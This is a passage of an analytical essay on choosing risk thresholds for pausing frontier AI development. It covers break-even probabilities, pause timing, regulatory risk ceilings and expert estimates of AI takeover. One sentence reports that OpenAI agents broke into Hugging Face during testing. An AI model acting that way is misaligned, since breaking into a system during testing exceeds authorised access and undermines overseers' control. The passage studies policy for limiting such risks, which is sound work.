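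Even when the risk is small, multiplying probability by deaths also ignores whether the deaths would happen together. If one in every 850,000 people died, there would be 400 deaths, and the country would otherwise continue as before. A 1 in 850,000 chance of losing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would be left to rebuild. People who consider that worse should set L higher than the multiplication suggests, which would lower their threshold further.

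Jones reports that Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against extinction risk even if it gives future generations no weight. A government that will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death from air pollution should, to be consistent, pay as much to prevent one from AI. Someone who doesn't care about the distant future can therefore still favour a low threshold for pausing. But if a pause delays cures, the government should, by the same reasoning, count each death caused by the delay at $10 million.

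### Weighing growth against extinction

A pause might also delay higher living standards, whose value depends on how much people gain from becoming even richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) tries to work out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and shows that the answer depends strongly on the size of that gain.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so another year of AI is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, the loss equals 12 per cent of consumption, which exceeds the gain,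 and people should not use the AI at all.

As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. In this model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses value. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar, people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

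Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. In a second version, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of one more dollar after consumption doubles | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
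|---|---|---|
| **About a half** | 35% | 57% |
| **A quarter** | 4.9% | 29% |
| **An eighth** | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would barely change the lower two rows and would raise the 4.9 per cent cut-off only to 7.1 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, since a year of life becomes worth more to people as they grow richer.

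Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it, so they aren't thresholds for a temporary pause. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. But his results do show which delayed benefits should have a high value in C. Delaying faster growth by two weeks would do very little harm to people who are already comfortable, but delaying a cure for cancer by that long could do a great deal.

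People will also disagree about C because they have different things to gain. Jones expects poor people to accept bigger gambles than rich people, since extra income would improve their lives more. Bostrom adds that old and sick people gain most from an early launch, as they may not survive a delay. A threshold set only by healthy, well-paid engineers would probably put too little value on what poor, old and sick people lose from a delay.

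### How much a country should spend

In his later paper, Jones works out how much a country should spend each year to reduce the risk, assuming it will develop AI anyway. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

He assumes that the chance of extinction within ten years is 1 per cent and that safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, even for people who care only about their own lives.

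A rougher calculation, with fixed values for life and money, gives about 40 per cent. The full model gives a lower answer partly because each additional dollar of safety spending removes less risk, and partly because people feel the loss of each dollar more as they give up more of their income. A model like this one is therefore necessary for large risks and large budgets, but not for a pause costing $6 a person.

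Jones can only guess at many of these inputs, so he repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. Gilson notes that 1 per cent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. A pause that costs $2 billion is small by comparison.

But in a third of the runs the right amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. The high value of life didn't change that result, and it also can't justify a pause that removes almost none of the risk.

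### Counting future generations

L is larger if it includes the lives of later generations, which extinction would prevent from existing. In one version of his spending model, Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population. He values each of its members' lives at twice an average adult's remaining life, because they would live their whole lives after the danger had passed. This triples L and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. For a $2 billion pause, it lowers the threshold probability of human extinction from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 60 million.

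Some philosophers argue for counting far more people, possibly trillions. With one trillion future lives, each valued like a present one, L would be 126 times as large and the threshold would be 1 in 2.5 billion. Häggström recalls Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström cares about future generations but was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that claim literally.

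One objection to counting these lives is that people who never exist don't lose anything. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm. A critic of Bostrom's paper answered with a thought experiment in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. The critic argued that almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though it kills nobody.

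Others doubt that most people give the distant future much weight. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on services for today's citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste, and often leave debts to later generations. A commenter cited a survey in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when researchers asked them about it in the simplest way. But this evidence suggests only that people give future lives less weight than their own, not that they give them none.

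Giving even a modest weight to future generations can make a large difference. Another commenter reworked one of Bostrom's models of delay, in which AI starts with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year. People who cared only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months before launching, but they would wait 11 years if they were willing to give up a tenth of it to protect future generations. The commenter called the method crude, but the result suggests that Bostrom's case for speed depends heavily on ignoring future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors should accept larger risks.

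Jones seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When he gives the future more weight and AI also halves the death rate, the highest risk worth taking rises above 90 per cent, because he compares adopting AI with rejecting it forever, which would deny longer lives to every later generation. A two-week pause would deny them almost nothing, so for a temporary pause, future generations add a great deal to L and very little to the delay costs in C.

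However, a pause also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. Suppose these dangers create a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove it. A two-week delay then adds a risk of about 0.004 per cent. If the pause removes half the risk from AI, it makes extinction less likely overall only if p is above 0.008 per cent, or about 1 in 13,000. Increasing L cannot lower the threshold below that level, because extinction from either cause would destroy the same future and so L multiplies both risks equally.

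### Thresholds under different valuations

The table gives the break-even probability for a two-week pause that removes half the risk, with each life valued at $10 million. Adding delayed cures to C can raise the break-even probability for human extinction more than ten thousandfold, from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 1,700. A developer therefore can't choose a threshold from the size of the catastrophe alone.

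| Cost of the pause | Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Costly accident: $21 billion | 19%, or about 1 in 5 |
| $2 billion | Earlier example: $1 trillion | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| $2 billion | National disaster: $14 trillion | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,500 |
| $2 billion | Everyone in the United States: $3,400 trillion | 1 in 850,000 |
| $2 billion | Everyone alive: $80,000 trillion | 1 in 20 million |
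| $2 billion | Everyone alive and one future generation | 1 in 60 million |
| $2 billion and 240,000 deaths from delayed cures | Everyone alive | 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000 |
| $2 billion and 2.4 million deaths from delayed cures | Everyone alive | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700 |
| $2 billion and two more weeks of other extinction risks | Everyone alive and all future generations | At least 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000 |

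## What a pause buys and when to take it

Most of the break-even probabilities so far assume that a two-week pause halves the risk. But a developer that stops for two weeks, learns nothing and restarts will face the same danger as before.

A pause has lasting value only if something changes during it. Researchers may find a way to make the model safer, or they may discover through testing that it is more dangerous than anyone thought, which leads the developer to change its plans. A pause also protects people from the dangers of the paused work, but only until the developer resumes it.

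### How small monthly risks add up

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard stays at 1 per cent a month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent. The risk is therefore about 11 per cent over one year and about 45 per cent over five.

When the hazard changes from month to month, we can add up the monthly values to get the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−H). Twelve months at 0.01 give an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11 per cent. H can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. An H of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

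A regulator could set a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard each developer may create. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives the example of a limit of less than 1 per cent existential risk a month for each company, as judged by independent assessors. The project's forecasters call this kind of ceiling their best guess at the ideal regulation, but they warn that it needs more preparation than simpler rules and may be hard to run competently. Even a ceiling that worked perfectly would permit a lot of danger, because three companies each running a risk of 1 per cent a month would together create a risk of about 30 per cent a year.

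### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished the danger of staying in a situation from the danger of moving to a new one. For AI, the first, called state hazard, is the danger of having a model in use. It builds up over time, because a model that runs inside thousands of companies could act against its developer's intentions on any day. The second, called step hazard, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. In the simplest risk models, step hazard is the same whether the advance takes two months or four.

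A pause in development postpones the step hazard but doesn't reduce it unless the developer makes the step safer or decides not to take it. The state hazard continues unless the developer also withdraws its existing models, because people go on using them.

The economist Li Gan works out when a month's pause lowers the total risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the hazard of spending a month at the current level. The pause lowers the total when

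mA > w

Suppose the remaining hazard is 0.5 and a month's research would remove 8 per cent of it, or 0.04. A month's pause then makes catastrophe less likely if keeping the current model running for another month adds 0.01, but more likely if it adds 0.05.

Gan applies this condition to an imagined 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. If development continues at full speed, there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during the period. A month's pause at the start adds only 0.002 of state hazard and removes about 0.12 of the hazard ahead. By month 16, the same pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

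The benefit also depends on how the developer uses the computing power that a pause frees. If it goes to safety research, a month's pause lowers the risk until almost month 17. If it all goes to customers, pausing stops helping before month 15.

In Gan's model, a year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power devoted to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, so the pause's effectiveness, e, is 0.8. But the condition mA > w concerns only risk, and a pause that meets it may still remove too little risk to be worthwhile.

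### When slowing down adds danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish risk caused by the passing of time from risk caused by progress. The distinction supports an argument against slowing down, since staying longer at a dangerous level of technology adds risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower developer takes the same steps but is exposed to each model for longer.

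Gan estimates how large the effect could be if safety research were useless. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of a company's computing power, instead of the usual 50, lengthens the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers work with models 21 months out of date raises the probability by 16.8 points. In both cases e is negative, so the policy would be a mistake however large the loss from a catastrophe.

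A complete stop can be better than a slowdown, even if safety research is useless, because the supply of computing power grows during the stop. When the developer restarts, it can pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for this reason alone, while one that starts after month 13 raises it.

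However, that result assumes that moving fast doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, rushing to catch up could cancel the benefit. Bostrom lists this problem, known as an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that a world that had paused would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI systems first.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Gan's condition leaves out people who die of other causes during a pause. Those deaths are central to Bostrom's models, and we can use his simplest assumptions to derive a cut-off, the risk below which a developer should stop waiting and launch.

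Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety work lowers P by gP a year. People die at a rate of m0 a year before the launch and m1 a year after a successful one. After a successful launch they therefore live another 1/m1 years on average, so a launch with risk P gives them an expected (1 − P)/m1 years.

For each year of waiting, people gain gP/m1 years because the launch becomes safer, plus the year they live while they wait. They lose m0(1 − P)/m1 years, because a fraction m0 of them die before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile when

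gP/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives

P > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + g)

This is the break-even probability for a very short pause, measured in life-years instead of money. Bostrom's figures for m0 and m1 are 1/40 and 1/1,400. If safety work achieves nothing, g is zero and the cut-off is 97 per cent, because waiting is then no better than never launching. With g at 0.2 a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 11 per cent, and with g at 0.5, until it falls to about 5 per cent.

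Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch date instead of a cut-off, but the result is the same because the risk falls to exactly the cut-off on that date. He measures progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year, which is slightly different from g. A yearly fall of 20 per cent corresponds to a g of 0.22. The table uses his measure.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
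|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom's own tables show the same pattern. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. An early launch is better when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. He also finds that a low starting risk justifies a delay only when progress is exceptionally fast, and then only of a couple of months. The rule gives a wait of seven weeks for a starting risk of 1 per cent that falls by 99 per cent a year.

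Giving less weight to distant years lowers the cut-off. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year adds 0.03 to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the cut-off from 97 to 44 per cent with no safety progress and from 11 to 9.5 per cent when g is 0.2.

Caring about future generations makes a far bigger difference. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines when to launch a superintelligence that could protect humanity from other existential threats. Individual deaths from old age no longer count, and the downside of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If that chance is again 0.1 per cent a year before the launch and zero afterwards, the cut-off with g at 0.2 falls from 11 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would take another 15 years to reach.

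### Counting the growth that people miss

A pause also delays economic growth. Jones's model of growth and extinction risk had no option to pause, so Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added one. In this version, AI raises growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent.

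The pause made people worse off in most of the cases Houlden tried, because they lost more from the delay than they gained in safety. It helped only if extra consumption stayed fairly valuable as people grew richer, and either people gave the future a lot of weight or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 per cent.

Those results are for weak pauses, which remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by roughly 10 or 20 per cent each year of the pause. The original results suggested that pausing at all was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either people discounted the future little or extra consumption kept much of its value.

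In August 2025, however, Houlden reported a mistake in the code behind those results. The code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence against long pauses. Houlden also warned against taking the model's numbers literally.

### Why the best pause might come late

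The waiting rule assumes that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to jump once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study that system instead of its weaker predecessors. They can examine how it behaves under controlled conditions and may be able to use it to help with the research. He calls this jump in progress a "safety windfall".

In his multiphase model, progress is moderate until such a system exists. It is then very rapid for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. After that, it returns to about its original rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

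The waiting rule helps explain why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. The cut-offs for these periods are about 2, 8 and 32 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, three months of work lower it to 15 per cent and the following year lowers it to 11 per cent. The developer should then launch, because 11 per cent is still above the 8 per cent cut-off for that year but well below the 32 per cent cut-off for the period that follows. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the developer should launch after three months.

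In Bostrom's own calculations, which also allow for discounting and caution, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because when the decision-maker can also choose the speed of earlier development, it is often best to hurry to the point where the rapid safety work can begin and then slow down.

This advice relies on the developer being able to pause once the system is finished. A developer that hurries gives up some early safety research in exchange for a later pause, which competitors or its own managers may not allow. The advice also relies on keeping the finished system harmless during the pause. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so it poses no danger while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, which suggests this assumption is too optimistic.

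Gan does count the hazard of holding a dangerous model, and finds that a year-long pause usually works best at the start. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, as it might with better models to study, because an early discovery protects people from every later model. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start is out of date by the end, the best time to pause moves to month 2, but the benefit of waiting until then is negligible.

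When both things happen, the best time to pause is month 9, and pausing then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 48 points instead of 45. The case for a late pause is therefore weaker than in Bostrom's models, unless researchers can study a finished system safely. If they can, Bostrom's safety windfall could be much larger than the threefold improvement that Gan considers.

### Waiting for information

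A pause can be valuable even if it doesn't make the model safer, because the developer may learn that it shouldn't be released. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about building on wild land. If we leave a valley alone, we can still build there next year, but we can't restore the valley once we have built. When we expect to know more next year, waiting can be worthwhile even if the expected benefits of building now exceed the costs. Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

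Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits if it is safe, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000, or $9.8 billion, so releasing it seems better than scrapping it. If a month's delay costs $2 billion and allows a test that would certainly reveal the danger, waiting is worth 0.99 × 20 − 2, or $17.8 billion. If the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, it averts $1 billion of expected loss, which is less than the delay costs, and the developer should release the model now.

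Real tests are somewhere in between. In Bostrom's testing model, a new system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. Developers run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth.

The average risk at the start is 50 per cent. If we ignore the safety work, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. Developers learn less from later passes. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk eight times in ten, so it takes many tests to tell them apart.

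With tests like these, a developer should base the length of the pause on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Under Bostrom's best policy, the developer typically launches within a year or two unless the risk at the start is high. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

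Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may prove harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. They find that industries should adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the harm would grow with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

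Their argument is weaker if people learn about the danger only by using the technology, because delay then also postpones the discovery. Joshua Gans (a different economist from Li Gan) makes this objection in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He therefore thinks that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can abandon the technology if it goes wrong.

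Learning from use is a good reason to release a model that might give bad tax advice, since customers will notice the mistakes and the developer can correct them. But if a model might escape human control, people may not get a chance to use what they learn, so this is a poor reason to release it. The developer may still learn from use by first giving the model to a few customers and limiting its access to tools. Pausing wider release then has fewer drawbacks, and the developer still gets information.

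### Keeping to a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may want to limit the danger without letting development fall too far behind. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on how late any advance may arrive. The answer depends on how much safer a month of research makes later models, and nobody has measured that.

In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling on the hazard is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent. No advance can be delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival would catch up in about a year. Without any safety research, the hazard from keeping the final model in use would be 57 times the ceiling for the three companies combined, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling. If all available computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9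 months, for a total of about 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the necessary safety work would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive, no policy could both complete that work and keep the delay within 12 months. Even at 0.57, developers would have no computing power left to build the models.

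Gan then describes a policy that does leave room for development. For the first year, companies stop improving their models and use all their computing power for safety research. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so afterward they can develop new models at the original speed with an eighth of it instead of half. They use the other seven eighths for safety research. Companies can keep both promises under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

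At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but they receive no services at all for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without revenue, and hospitals and businesses that already rely on AI would have to manage without it.

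The table compares this policy with two that serve customers sooner.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research for a year, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% at a productivity of 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
| Safety research for 7.5 months, then 40% of computing power for safety | 1 | 8% at a productivity of 1 | 4.1% |
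| Safety research for a year, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% at a productivity of 1 | 4.7% |

Customers would lose much less if there were evidence that safety research works well. If the regulator could rule out research productivity below the level Gan assumes, it could choose the policy under which customers lose 4.1 per cent of services instead of the one under which they lose 13 per cent.

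These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the year's lead all come from the project, and Gan chose the assumed productivity of safety research to match its view that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Others think the risk is much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower risk leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed fixed, it would be easier to meet.

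Staying within the ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the three companies stayed exactly at it for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policies lead to a much lower probability because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk should therefore also limit cumulative hazard.

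If a company promises to hold back until the hazard falls below a ceiling but sets no deadline, the length of the delay is left open. In one version of Gan's model, companies slow down whenever they reach the ceiling and put the freed computing power into safety research. The resulting delay is a year if that research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

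## Choosing a threshold when the probability is unknown

A developer needs an estimate of p to compare it with p*, but can't get one by counting past AI catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

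### How far the estimates differ

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists published estimates ranging from effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Less extreme forecasters disagree too, partly because they answer different questions.

The AI Futures Project gave its 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover during 18 months of full-speed development only "for the sake of example". Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a takeover before 2100 by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at 25 per cent. That figure combines the estimates of 11 members, which ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent. The combined estimate of five members who had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, was 14 per cent.

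Surveys of AI researchers give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which one group of researchers gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, and the gap shows how rough these estimates are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that the question's framing inflates the answers.

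A newer round of the survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only 10 per cent of invited researchers took part, and the sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies. A lower estimate, of about 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, came from an earlier forecasting tournament, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

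Suppose a developer put each of these figures straight into the formula for a $2 billion pause and a $1 trillion loss.

| Estimate | Pause removes 50% of the risk (p* = 0.4%) | Pause removes 1% of the risk (p* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, AI Futures Project | Pause | Pause |
| 25%, Samotsvety | Pause | Pause |
| 10%, newer survey median in Portfolio | Pause | Go on |
| 5%, lower median in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Pause | Go on |
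| 3%, tournament figure in IDM | Pause | Go on |

If the pause halves the risk, the forecasters in the table can agree to pause despite their different estimates. Only someone close to LeCun's view would continue development. If the pause removes only 1 per cent of the risk, the decision depends on whose estimate the developer accepts.

### Matching an estimate to a decision

The table is too simple, because p should cover only the activity a pause would stop, and most of these estimates cover the whole industry for decades. Suppose 100 frontier training runs share the total risk equally, and a two-week pause would halve the risk from one of them. A total risk of 5 per cent then means about 0.05 per cent per run, and 10 per cent means about 0.1 per cent.

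The threshold must also be based on the same loss as the probability estimates, which concern extinction or something comparably bad, far worse than a $1 trillion accident. On the most generous assumptions about delayed cures, the threshold for a two-week pause was 0.06 per cent. A developer who believes the 5 per cent figure should then continue, though only by a narrow margin, while one who believes 10 per cent should pause, so the decision could depend on how a survey question was worded. If the pause delays only a tenth as many cures, the threshold falls to 0.006 per cent, and even a total risk of 3 per cent justifies pausing.

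Estimates of the probability of smaller disasters are much higher. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 62 per cent among experts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, where a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic. For a loss of that size, p* for the two-week pause is 4 per cent. Combining the 62 per cent with the loss from extinction would greatly overstate the case for pausing.

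The formula also needs the probability of catastrophe if work continues. A forecaster who expects companies to stop when things look bad will give a lower probability. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI stated his assumption when he estimated a 70 per cent risk of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

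A developer that can't decide between forecasters should average their estimates, giving more weight to those it trusts more. Expected loss is proportional to p, so it depends only on this average. If the developer is 98 per cent sure that the risk is zero and gives the other 2 per cent of its confidence to an estimate of 25 per cent, its average is 0.5 per cent. That is above the 0.4 per cent threshold, so being 98 per cent sure that LeCun is right isn't enough to justify continuing.

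Averaging forecasts gives alarming ones a lot of influence, and a forecaster can raise the average by naming a higher number. Each forecast's weight should therefore depend on the forecaster's reasons and record. Choosing these weights is still hard, because the people who have studied AI risk most closely often chose the subject out of worry, and many machine-learning experts know little about AI safety.

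### When a tiny estimate rests on a mistake

Suppose a developer's safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

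where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is about 1 in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. Together they make 11 in a million, or about 1 in 91,000, and the possibility of a mistake accounts for roughly nine tenths of the total.

The correction can reverse a decision. For a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States, the threshold p* was about 1 in 850,000. The report's own figure is slightly below that, so the developer would continue, but the corrected figure is nine times the threshold, so the developer would pause.

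A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. The flaw may be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 megatons because of reactions involving one form of lithium that their model left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

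The 1 per cent is much harder to defend. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 1,000 instead, the corrected figure is 1 in 500,000. The formula can show that one in a million is too low, but not what the right number is.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate of 10 per cent as often as raise it, because there is plenty of room on both sides. An estimate of one in a million can hardly go down, so almost any doubt pushes it up. Correcting for doubt therefore barely affects the survey figures, but it is a serious problem for a developer who claims near-certain safety.

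The developer can reduce the problem with a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in a million, and the extra risk falls to 1 in 100 million. Two arguments that rely on the same safety tests are not independent, though, because a fault in the tests would undermine both.

### The particle colliders

In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that could turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars. From this they calculated very small upper limits on the risk.

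One group's main limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious assumptions gave a limit of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of its paper, that group had said that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but it withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

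These were upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent objected that the limits alone could not justify the reassurance the public received. British policy on radioactive waste didn't accept more than a one in a million yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Kent calculated that the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁵ to be consistent with that policy. He conceded that this standard may be too strict because it leaves out the benefits of the research.

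The safety arguments also contained mistakes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, reports that two of the early safety papers had serious errors that understated the risk. Earth's survival was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this and repaired the argument five years after the collider started running. Their new limit on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw may be small.

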